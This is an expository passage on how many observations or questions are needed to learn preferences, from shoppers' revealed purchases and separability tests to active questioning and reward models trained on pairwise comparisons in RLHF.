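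CES utilities have a similar problem when prices barely change. Suppose the shop records coffee and tea to the nearest hundredth of a unit, and the price of tea rises by 2% instead of doubling. The recorded amounts are 0.40 units of coffee and 0.10 of tea on both days, so the shopper looks like a Leontief shopper, who never substitutes. If the price rises by 3%, the recorded tea falls to 0.09 and the learner estimates ρ at 0.72 instead of 0.5.

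Nearly linear utilities are hard to measure at any prices. With ρ = 0.9 and the same weights, she buys 1,024 times as much coffee as tea when their prices are equal. Few shops could record her tea purchases accurately enough for the weights to be recovered.

If her quantities also vary at random, the learner has to average over many purchases. Taking logarithms of the CES equation gives a straight line:

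log(x_j/x_k) = σ log(a_j/a_k) − σ log(p_j/p_k), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Two purchases determine the line if the data are exact, but noisy data require a regression. If the noise in the log quantity ratio has standard deviation *s* and the log price ratio has standard deviation *t*, the standard error of σ after *n* purchases is about s/(t√n). With about 20% noise in the quantity ratio and 10% variation in the price ratio, estimating an elasticity of 2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 purchases. Halving the standard error takes four times as many.

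Noise of this kind increases the number of purchases that must be observed but does not make learning impossible. Gauthier and colleagues note that demand functions satisfying their Lipschitz condition remain learnable when measurement errors average zero and have finite variance.

Occasional lapses need a different method. If she follows the pancake recipe exactly on most days and ignores it on the others, the learner can look for the proportions that occur most often. A single purchase is enough to specify these proportions, so Balcan and colleagues' agnostic compression bound requires on the order of log(1/(εδ))/ε² purchases, however many ingredients there are. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 2,400 without the constant. This method doesn't help with rounding or small daily variation, because then hardly any purchase matches the recipe exactly.

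With so few data, an observer can assume the wrong class of utility without noticing. An observer who assumes a Leontief utility and sees the CES shopper buy 0.4 units of coffee and 0.1 of tea will predict that she buys four times as much coffee as tea at all prices. If the price of coffee doubles, she will actually buy equal amounts of the two, and the predicted bundle would be worth about 7% less to her than the one she chooses. The observer can't detect the error from the first purchase, because any purchase that includes every good fits some Leontief utility.

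Two purchases of two goods can't refute a CES utility, provided the consumer shifts towards the good that has become relatively cheaper. With three or more goods, each pair of goods gives its own estimate of the substitution parameter ρ. If these estimates disagree by more than noise can explain, the utility is not CES.

### Enough data but too much computation

A learner can observe enough purchases and still lack a practical way to find a utility function that fits them. This computational hardness doesn't change the sample complexity, which assumes unlimited computing time.

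Weak separability, a well-studied case, means that a shopper's ranking of bundles within one group of goods doesn't depend on their consumption of other goods. Echenique (2014) points out in *Testing for separability is hard* that economists assume it whenever they study supermarket purchases separately from a household's other decisions, but almost never test it.

Additive separability is stricter than weak separability, because the utilities of the groups must add up. It is also much easier to test. According to Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, its conditions are linear, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time test for weak separability, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data.

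Assuming additive or weak separability can make a theory of choice much more restrictive. Crawford and Tian simulated sets of ten purchases from 24 goods, dividing each budget among the goods at random. Even so, 99.96% of the sets satisfied GARP, so some utility function fitted them. When the goods were divided into six groups of four, only 0.5% of the sets fitted an additively separable utility and at most 7% fitted a weakly separable one. The 7% is an upper limit because they could check only necessary conditions for weak separability.

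Echenique proves that testing weak separability is NP-complete, even with nine goods. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. Such a method for any NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

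Echenique's proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into shopping data. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For each variable, he constructs two bundles of the same two goods that no purchase compares directly. Preferring one bundle stands for "true" and preferring the other for "false". He turns each clause into six purchases, with prices chosen so that the preferences form a cycle exactly when all three of the clause's conditions fail.

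Under separability, the shopper's ranking of the two bundles can't depend on the other seven goods, so each variable must have the same value in every clause. The purchases therefore fit a separable utility exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An earlier proof by Laurens Cherchye, Thomas Demuynck and Bram De Rock required the number of goods to grow with the data. Echenique considers a fixed number more relevant because most studies use only a few goods.

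NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real data may be easier to test. *Revealed preference tests for weak separability* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2015) also proves that the test is hard, but offers an integer programming method for applying it to real data. In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025), an NP-complete test of a different theory, about the exchange of houses, took seconds to decide every market in the data.

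Gauthier and colleagues avoid the hard computation by accepting a small risk of rejecting separability for a shopper whose preferences are separable. They fit a smooth demand function to the purchases and check whether its responses to prices and income are close to what separability requires. This method takes less computing time but needs more data, because it requires enough purchases to estimate the demand function.

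### A shopper with limited computing time

Finding the best affordable bundle can also be hard for the shopper. If the shop sells only whole items, for example, the problem can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. But *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2011) proves that if any utility function rationalises a finite set of purchases, so does one that is easy to maximise. Past purchases alone therefore cannot show that a consumer has solved an intractable problem.

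Zadimoghaddam and Roth reply that a function fitted this way need not predict future purchases. If a shopper really maximised an intractable utility, and an easily maximised function predicted her future purchases, maximising that function would quickly solve the intractable problem.

Their reply relies on accurate predictions for every distribution of prices and budgets, because a function that predicts well for one distribution might fail on the hard cases. But if for each distribution there is an efficient function that predicts well, a majority vote among a moderate number of these functions gives the right answer in every case.

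Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, finds that limited computing time does restrict behaviour when a theory must cover every menu a person might face, not just a finite record of choices. He considers someone who makes many risky decisions at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. If she maximises expected utility, treats the assets as interchangeable and can choose in polynomial time, then her utility must be additively separable across the assets, assuming P ≠ NP. An investor who cares only about her total income must then be risk-neutral, because with any other attitude to risk, the value of income from one asset depends on income from the others.

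Camara's later essay *Tractable Choice* answers the objection that hard menus may be rare. He argues that a person who chooses the best option from only 99% of menus may be acting sensibly, but she isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice from every menu.

Camara also extends the theorem to goods that aren't interchangeable. The decision-maker's utility must then be "Hadwiger separable", which allows some interactions between goods but limits how many. This theorem assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Camara's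 version is stronger because it also rules out fast algorithms that receive extra advice for each input size, so a fast algorithm that needs no advice refutes it too. His proof is still valid, but because its assumption is false, it no longer shows that utilities outside this class are intractable. The converse, that expected utility is tractable to maximise for utilities within the class, never relied on the hypothesis.

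The refutation doesn't affect the NP-hardness results, including Echenique's, because P ≠ NP remains an open conjecture. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

Another of Camara's theorems is also still supported, since it assumes only that NP-complete problems remain hard even for algorithms with such advice. He shows that, for many objectives, a person with limited computing time can't both guarantee herself some fixed share of the best possible result and choose as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some shortcuts guarantee her at least half of the best result, but no expected utility function fits all the choices they produce. An observer who assumes expected utility is then in the agnostic setting, even if the person carries out her shortcut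 without error.

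## Choosing the questions instead of waiting for choices

A shop that sets prices can learn a customer's tastes much faster than an observer who waits for prices to change. For the coffee drinker with linear utility, an observer can predict her choice between coffee and tea with ε = δ = 0.05 after 74 days of purchases. A shop that chooses each day's prices, and knows how often each price ratio normally occurs, needs five days and runs no risk of an unlucky sample.

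The observer, a passive learner, learns something new only when the day's price ratio falls in the gap where her switching point *a* might still lie. Once that gap contains a share ε of days, the observer waits 1/ε days on average for the next informative one. The shop, an active learner, can set the price ratio in the middle of the gap every day, so each purchase rules out half of it. After *q* purchases the gap contains a share 1/2^q of days, so log₂(1/ε) purchases are enough. Cutting the error from 5% to 0.01% raises the number of purchases needed from 5 to 14 for the shop and from 74 to about 36,900 for the observer. No other way of choosing prices needs fewer purchases in the worst case, because *q* two-way choices can produce at most 2^q different records.

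### Halving the range of a ratio

Suppose the true value of *a* is 2.2, but the shop knows only that it lies between 1/16 and 16. The shop sets each price ratio at the geometric mean of the current bounds, so each choice halves the range on a logarithmic scale.

| Question | Price of coffee ÷ price of tea | Purchase | Remaining range for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | coffee | 1 to 16 |
| 2 | 4 | tea | 1 to 4 |
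| 3 | 2 | coffee | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | tea | 2 to 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.38 | tea | 2 to 2.38 |
| 6 | 2.18 | coffee | 2.18 to 2.38 |
| 7 | 2.28 | tea | 2.18 to 2.28 |
| 8 | 2.23 | tea | 2.18 to 2.23 |
| 9 | 2.205 | tea | 2.181 to 2.205 |
| 10 | 2.193 | coffee | 2.193 to 2.205 |

After ten questions the bounds are about half a percent apart, whatever the value of *a*. Halving on the ordinary scale would take up to 15 questions to bring the bounds within 1% of each other, because 1% of a ratio near 1/16 is a very small absolute difference. An observer who saw random price ratios, spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, would need about 1,100 days to narrow the gap to 1% on average.

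Balcan and colleagues use binary search to learn a linear utility over *d* goods. Their learner sets both the prices and the budget. It first sets a budget that covers everything, and the shopper leaves out any good that is worthless to her. The learner then compares each remaining good *j* with good 1 by making all the others too expensive to buy and giving her only enough money for one of the two. As in the all-pairs algorithm, each purchase gives a lower or an upper bound on a_j/a_1.

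The search can find the exact ratio only if the values have a limited number of digits. If they are in proportion to whole numbers with at most *b* binary digits, two different ratios differ by more than 1/2^(2b), so a narrow enough range contains only one candidate. The algorithm asks 4b + 1 questions per ratio, so the total grows in proportion to *b* times the number of goods. For ten goods with values up to 1,023, 370 questions are enough to find every relative value exactly. The best passive bound was 311 purchases, but that allows 5% of predictions to be wrong.

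For separable utilities made of straight segments, the learner finds each segment's slope in the same way, with enough extra budget to get the shopper through the earlier segments. It finds the segment's length by varying the budget. In the earlier example with coffee and soap at $1 each, the shopper spends her first 50 cents on the more valuable half of the coffee, then starts on soap, so the budget at which she starts buying soap gives the length. The number of questions grows in proportion to bits × segments × goods, and is roughly 1,700 for ten goods with three segments each and *b* = 10.

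### What one wrong answer does

Binary search is fragile because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. Suppose the coffee drinker buys tea by mistake on day 1. The shop concludes that *a* is below 1 and tests only lower ratios from then on. She correctly buys coffee on the other nine days, the range closes in on 1, and the final estimate is less than half the true value. A mistake on day 10 would have put the estimate off by less than 1%.

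If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. If the shop asks each question seven times and takes the majority answer, all ten majorities are right about 97% of the time, but the shop has to ask 70 questions. In general, the number of repeats per question only has to grow in proportion to log(n/δ), where n is the number of distinct questions.

Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent, and a person who remembers her last answer may give it again. Repetition also takes many more answers if people make more mistakes when options are close, because binary search converges on questions where the options are nearly tied. Distinguishing a 51% preference from a coin flip takes several thousand answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the error rate approaches 50% as two options become equally good, halving the error in *a*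 takes about four times as many answers, however well the learner picks its questions. The logarithmic count therefore applies to people who answer reliably even when they barely prefer one option to the other.

### Buyers who want only a few items

With many goods, a single purchase can reveal much more than one yes-or-no answer. Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, study a buyer who wants at most *k* whole items and has no budget limit. She takes the *k* items whose value exceeds their price by the most, or fewer if fewer are worth buying. If each of *d* items is worth a whole number of dollars up to *W*, and *k* is much smaller than *d*, a seller who sets the prices can learn every value in about

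d log W/(k log(d/k)) + d/k

rounds. Zhang and Conitzer prove that neither term is avoidable. The first compares the information in *d* unknown values with the most that a choice of *k* items can reveal. The second arises because a single worthless item among equally valuable ones can stay hidden until the seller has tested nearly all of them, *k* at a time.

With ordinary halving, if the seller prices 100 items in the middle of their ranges and the buyer takes one, the seller halves that item's range but learns little about the rest. Zhang and Conitzer instead price each item about 5% below the top of its range and offer it alongside a reference item whose value the seller already knows. If the buyer takes the reference item, every other range loses its top 5%. If she takes another item, its value must lie in the top 5% of its range, which is roughly as informative.

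For 100 items worth up to $1,023, the formula gives about 250 rounds for a buyer who wants one item and 66 for a buyer who wants five. A passive learner needs between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d(k ln d + ln(1/ε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε purchases, up to constants. Ignoring those constants, with ε = δ = 0.05, the range is 2,060 to 15,300 purchases for the buyer who wants one item and 2,060 to 52,100 for the buyer who wants five.

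The upper figures are probably far too high for typical prices. In Zhang and Conitzer's simulations with random prices and up to 100 items, 500 purchases brought the error below 10% in every case they tried. The error depended little on *d* or *k*.

### Prices chosen by an adversary

A franchise may want to predict sales even though its parent company sets the prices. In *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences*, Amin, Cummings and colleagues (2014) allow any sequence of prices, even one chosen by an adversary who reacts to the learner's past predictions. They give a mistake bound, which limits the total number of wrong predictions however many days the process lasts.

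The hostile seller described earlier could cause mistakes forever because the values could be any real numbers. Amin and colleagues therefore assume that values are multiples of a fixed step *g*, such as 0.01. A simple learner can then list every possible set of values, cross out those that past purchases contradict, and predict with one drawn at random from the rest. Its chance of a mistake equals the share of the remaining sets that the day's purchase will eliminate, so the expected number of mistakes is at most d ln(1/g + 1), or about 46 for ten goods valued in hundredths.

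That list has about 10²⁰ entries, so Amin and colleagues replace it with a continuous region of possible values and track its volume. This method is much faster, and they state a bound of order d² log(1/g) for it. But their proof assumes that a region of small volume must be narrow along the axis of some good, which is false for a thin diagonal sliver. For example, we may know that coffee and tea have almost equal values while each value could still be anything from 0 to 1. The proof therefore doesn't establish the bound for the faster method, although the slower method is sound.

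A mistake bound doesn't require a fixed distribution or independent days, so it still holds if the price of coffee doubles after a frost. A PAC guarantee doesn't cover that case, but the learner can use it to decide when to stop observing. A mistake bound can't be used this way because the adversary can save a difficult price for day 10,000.

If prices come from a fixed distribution, a mistake bound also limits the error rate. An expected 46 mistakes over 920 days is an average of 5%, so the prediction rule used on a randomly chosen day has an expected error of at most 5%. But PAC learnability doesn't guarantee a mistake bound. If the coffee drinker's *a* can be any real number, it is still PAC learnable, but there is no finite bound on the number of mistakes.

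### Asking about product attributes

Market researchers often ask people to choose between two hypothetical products and infer how much weight each person puts on each attribute, such as a headset's battery life. Each answer cuts the region of possible weights in two. The polyhedral method, an established technique from Olivier Toubia and colleagues, looks for questions that cut the region roughly in half across its longest axis. According to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026), this method works well in practice but has no proof of convergence, partly because successive cuts can be nearly parallel.

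Their own method draws the smallest ball that encloses the region. For *N* attributes whose weights sum to 1, it then asks N − 1 questions whose cuts pass through the ball's centre at right angles to each other. Each round shrinks the radius to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) of its previous value. The number of questions therefore grows with the logarithm of the desired precision, but roughly with the square of the number of attributes. If no weight is negative, getting the whole list of weights to within 0.01 takes at most 144 questions for five attributes and 801 for ten.

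Separate binary searches have a much better guarantee. Because the weights sum to 1, a product with 0.3 units of every attribute is worth exactly 0.3. If a customer prefers a product with only one unit of battery life over this one, her weight on battery life is above 0.3. Nine such questions on each of nine attributes, 81 in total, give the same precision for ten attributes. But customers may find such bare products hard to imagine.

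Weak preferences take more questions to learn. A firm redesigning a headset may mainly want to know whether customers like or dislike each attribute, which depends on the sign of its weight. The closer a weight is to zero, the more precisely the firm has to measure it to find the sign. In Wei and colleagues' bound for ten attributes, making the smallest weight ten times smaller adds about 350 questions, while separate binary searches need only three or four more per attribute. Both counts assume error-free answers. Bayesian methods allow for mistakes by updating the probability of each possible set of weights, so a wrong answer makes the true weights less likely without ruling them out.

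### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers who train reward models can choose which pairs of answers people compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that when labels are scarce, adaptive methods do better than picking pairs at random, which produces redundant comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports strong results from fewer labels, using two new rules for selecting pairs.

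The largest claimed reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model and matched the result of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, using another model to simulate the human choices. This tenfold gain combines the effect of better questions with that of two other changes. The baseline collected all its comparisons before training began, whereas the new method updated the model as choices came in and used a different training rule. A fairer baseline for question selection is their online variant that picks two of sixteen candidate answers at random. Their 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. They put the gains from earlier active methods at two- to fivefold.

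*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection using the same prompts, training and number of labels. The experiments used models of up to seven billion parameters, with other models as judges. Active selection did not consistently win more comparisons than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. That model's average benchmark scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points under random selection with two of the judges, but barely changed under active selection.

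The rule they tested picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in quality. This is quite unlike binary search. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for choosing near-ties instead, because their outcomes are hardest to predict. The negative result may therefore be due more to this rule than to active selection in general. Even so, logarithmic savings seem unlikely here, since people answer least reliably on near-ties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that many selection methods rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

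### People who answer strategically

An adaptive questioner gives people a reason to lie. If the coffee drinker buys tea on day 1, the shop next cuts the price of coffee to a quarter of the price of tea, so a single dishonest purchase gets her cheap coffee.

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, analyse the problem in laboratory experiments. Suppose an experimenter wants to know what sure amount a subject values as much as a lottery, and the true answer is $3. A binary search over $1 to $7 offers the subject a choice between the lottery and $4, then $2, then $3, and the experimenter carries out one of her three choices at random. If she is honest, she has a one-in-three chance of getting $4 and otherwise gets something worth $3 to her. She does better by pretending that her value is $5, because the offers are then $4, $6 and $5, and she has equal chances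 of getting the lottery, $6 or $5.

Echenique and Prasad address this by making the payment depend only on the final answer. The higher the value a subject reports, the lower the chance of receiving the sure amount. Under their assumptions, a subject whose value is one of the listed amounts overstates it by exactly one step. The experimenter can correct for this, and about log(1/ε) questions are still enough. But their proof works only if the chance falls very steeply. With 100 possible amounts, the chance for each amount must be less than 1/200 of the chance for the next lower amount, so most subjects would almost always get the lottery and have little reason to answer carefully.

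An older procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, seems more practical. After the last question, the experimenter draws a sure amount at random. The subject gets that amount if it exceeds the value she reported for the lottery, and gets the lottery otherwise. Her answers cannot affect the draw, so lying can only give her the option she likes less.

Getting honest answers need not take many extra questions in richer problems either. Echenique and Prasad give an algorithm that learns the probabilities someone assigns to *n* events by asking on the order of n^(3/2) log n × log(n/ε) questions, and it leaves her almost nothing to gain by lying. But their truthful method for preferences in general searches through all the possibilities, and the number of questions can be exponential in the number of parameters.

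People can also mislead an observer who only watches their choices, by changing what they buy. Amin and colleagues cite Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), who showed that a merchant can learn nothing from consumers who choose strategically without assuming that their utility is separable.

### When to observe and when to ask

The strongest reason to choose the questions is that ordinary purchases may never include the choices needed to learn a preference. In the shop where coffee never costs more than one and a half times as much as tea, setting unusual prices for a few days would show the price ratio at which the shopper switches. Choosing the questions also makes sense when each answer takes an expert's time.

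Those unusual prices can reduce the seller's profit, though. Amin and colleagues' profit-maximising merchant experiments for on the order of d log(1/g) days, and may earn far less than the best possible profit on each of them. By contrast, observing ordinary purchases costs the shop nothing extra, and the customer is spending her own money on things she will actually use.

Observation also gives a better check on the assumed kind of utility. Every question in a binary search lies inside the remaining range, so the answers always fit some value of *a*, even if the model is wrong. Suppose the shopper who takes a high price as a sign of quality buys coffee when its price is below 2.2 times that of tea, and again when it is above 8 times. The ten questions in the table would produce the same answers and the same estimate of about 2.2. A varied purchase record would expose the contradiction, and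 so would one extra question at a price ratio of 12. A learner that chooses its questions should therefore ask some in ranges it believes it has already ruled out.

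## Allowing for noise in pairwise comparisons

Most of the counts so far assume a shopper who never makes a mistake. People who compare a chatbot's answers often disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices, so AI developers fit preference data with a model that allows for errors. Errors raise the number of observations needed, but they can also show how strongly people prefer one option to another.

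### From comparisons to a reward model

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual procedure, using the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They sample several outputs for each prompt and ask a person, the annotator, to rank them or pick the better of two. They then fit a reward model to these judgments and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

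A comparison gives much less information than a purchase. One purchase gave the exact weight of every ingredient in the cook's pancake batter. A comparison has only two possible results, so it gives at most one bit. If the annotator picks the better output only 60% of the time, a comparison gives about 0.03 bits of information about which output is better.

Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a reward *r* and says that the annotator prefers A to B with probability

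1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person choosing between A and B picks A with probability 50% if the two have equal rewards, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If the only data are 100 comparisons between A and B, and A wins 60 of them, the estimated gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only the gaps between rewards.

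When an annotator ranks more than two outputs, developers can split the ranking into pairs and fit a model to those, as InstructGPT's developers did. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, but that fitting the model to whole rankings makes better use of a large sample. The pairs overlap, so the six pairs from a ranking of four outputs provide less information than six separate comparisons would.

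### Finding the better output and measuring the gap

Suppose developers collect repeated, independent comparisons to learn which of two outputs is better. If each answer is right with probability *p*, then by Hoeffding's inequality the majority of *n* answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2n(p − ½)²). For 95% confidence, about 150 answers are enough when *p* is 60%, and about 28 when it is 73%. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation gives 67 and 11.

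Measuring the size of the gap is a different problem. After *n* comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which gives these numbers:

| True reward gap | Better output wins | Comparisons to identify it with 95% confidence | Comparisons to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 67 | 420 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 15,000 |
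| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 2.2 million |

Large gaps are easy to detect but hard to measure. With a gap of 10, the worse output wins about one comparison in 22,000. A thousand straight wins for the better output would be unsurprising whether the gap was 7 or 10.

### A bound for linear rewards

A language model can produce too many outputs for developers to repeat every comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from some outputs to others. Zhu and colleagues study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the output. For a language model, these features can be the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.

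They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit after *n* comparisons is at most a constant times

(1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where 1/γ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

The error here is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true reward gaps, taken over the pairs that the annotators compared. *R* is the largest possible reward gap. (Their lemma has the largest reward of a single output in this place, but a gap can be twice that, and their theorem for rankings allows for it.)

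The factor 1/γ comes from the shape of the likelihood. Noise in the answers gives the likelihood a slight slope at the true weights, so it peaks elsewhere. The distance to the peak depends on the slope divided by the curvature. The slope is of order √(d/n), while each pair contributes curvature p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when one output almost always wins.

For ten features, δ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, the formula without its constant gives about 34,000 comparisons if *R* is 1 and 29 million if *R* is 5. The bound overstates the effect of *R* in large samples, because the number of comparisons needed then grows in proportion to 1/γ, as in the table, instead of 1/γ², though both grow exponentially in *R*.

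Developers who only want to predict which output people will usually prefer avoid this factor. They need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² comparisons, the agnostic rate, whatever the reward range. For ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 5,200 comparisons. As with shoppers, learning the utility function is harder than predicting choices.

### Features that no comparison tests

The bound covers only reward gaps like those in the data. Suppose the true reward depends on an output's accuracy and politeness, but the two outputs in every pair are equally accurate. The comparisons then reveal the weight on politeness but not the weight on accuracy. A reward model could give accuracy zero or negative weight and still have zero error on every pair the annotators saw.

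This is a problem of coverage, meaning how much the options in the compared pairs differ on the features that matter. Coverage is usually weak rather than absent. If accuracy differs in only one pair in 100, learning its weight takes about 100 times as many comparisons as it would if accuracy differed by the same amount in every pair.

Weak coverage is especially harmful when a system searches for the output with the highest score. Suppose output B has a utility 1 lower than the best output, and annotators compare B only once, with that best output. B wins the comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood fit scores B as far above the best output as the model allows, so the system chooses B. The expected loss is 0.27, no matter how many comparisons the annotators make between other outputs.

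Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an example with four options, choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size *n*. They recommend a pessimistic rule that subtracts a margin of error from each fitted reward, with larger margins for outputs that the comparisons cover poorly. In the same example, the loss under this rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. For the rule to work, the comparisons must cover the best outputs well, but not all the others.

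Developers can't compute these margins exactly for a large neural network. They often penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, which keeps its outputs similar to those the annotators compared. Zhu and colleagues' analysis gives a theoretical reason for this penalty.

### Avoiding the exponential factor

Until 2025, every known bound for online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons as training proceeds, grew exponentially with the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces this to which outputs are compared. If developers compare each new output with one from the original, much weaker model, the new output nearly always wins, so good and excellent outputs win almost equally often.

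Their algorithm replaces the opponent in stages. It trains a model to beat the current opponent, makes the result the next opponent, and repeats this about *R* times. Each stage gains at least a fixed amount of reward, so the opponent eventually becomes good enough for comparisons with it to be close. Leaving out logarithms, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best possible reward is of order

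dR⁷/ε².

*R*⁷ still grows quickly. For *R* = 5 it is about 78,000, compared with 23,000 for the factor 1/γ² in Zhu and colleagues' bound. For *R* = 10 it is 10 million, compared with 490 million for 1/γ². In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model, the new method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 38.2% for an earlier active method and 36.1% for a method that didn't explore actively.

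The method learns only enough to find good outputs, and it doesn't measure large gaps any better. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that even without deliberate exploration, the total loss under the Bradley–Terry model can grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound still contains a factor exponential in η, a parameter of the training objective.

Response times can help measure large reward gaps. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. The evidence grows faster when the gap is large, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

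If choices are coded as +1 and −1, the strength of preference equals the average choice divided by the average response time, in suitable units. When one output almost always wins, the average choice hardly changes as the preference gets stronger, but the average response time keeps falling. Under the model's assumptions, measuring a preference strength of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 timed comparisons, instead of 15,000 using choices alone. A strength of 10 takes about 2,000 instead of 2.2 million. For a strength of 1, the saving is only about 15%.

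Sawarni and colleagues prove that using response times removes the exponential factor for linear rewards, even when the developers don't choose the pairs. They tested the method on synthetic data and image preferences. The method may be harder to use with text, because the recorded time includes reading time, which depends on the text. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that response times improved predictions in an experiment where people chose between earlier and later payments.

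Response times might also help a reward model adapt to a new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only examples of a person's choices cannot adapt to every possible set of preferences, and that adding response times removes this limitation. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response times as a sign of preference strength, aiming to train reward models on less data.

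### Margin and connectivity

A reward model can rank two outputs correctly even if its estimate of the gap is poor. If the true gap is 3, an estimate of 1 or 5 still has the right sign. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use this fact to bound the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. For any threshold *k*, that share is at least

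(share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − (constant × complexity)/(k² × connectivity).

The true gap is the margin. The complexity term depends on the hypothesis class and shrinks as the sample grows.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the utility gaps in the test pairs. Suppose annotators compare ten outputs in a chain, each with the next. To estimate the gap between the two ends, developers must add nine noisy gaps, so the variance is nine times that of a direct comparison. If annotators compare every output with the same one, at most two gaps separate any pair. For linear rewards, connectivity is low when some combination of features hardly differs between the two outputs in each compared pair, which is the coverage problem again.

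The definition also applies to neural networks, but the more general bound improves more slowly as comparisons are added. Halving the root-mean-square error in the gaps takes about 16 times as many comparisons under Pukdee and colleagues' bound, but only four times as many under Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards.

Pukdee and colleagues measured both quantities on real data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

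| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which suggests that connectivity matters. But four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high.

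### Picking the best of several outputs

Developers often make preference pairs by sampling *N* outputs and labelling the best as preferred and another from the same batch as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find that a larger *N* increases the margin but reduces connectivity.

The margin is easiest to calculate when the rejected output is a separate random draw. If there are many possible outputs, each rare, the fitted gap between two of them is (N − 1) × ln(F/F′), where *F* and *F′* are the shares of outputs each beats. For outputs at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 when *N* is 2 and 6.1 when *N* is 16. But as *N* grows, the preferred output is almost always close to the top, so the data contain few comparisons between middling outputs. If the rejected output is the worst of *N* draws, nearly every comparison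 is between an excellent output and a terrible one, and connectivity shrinks exponentially as *N* grows.

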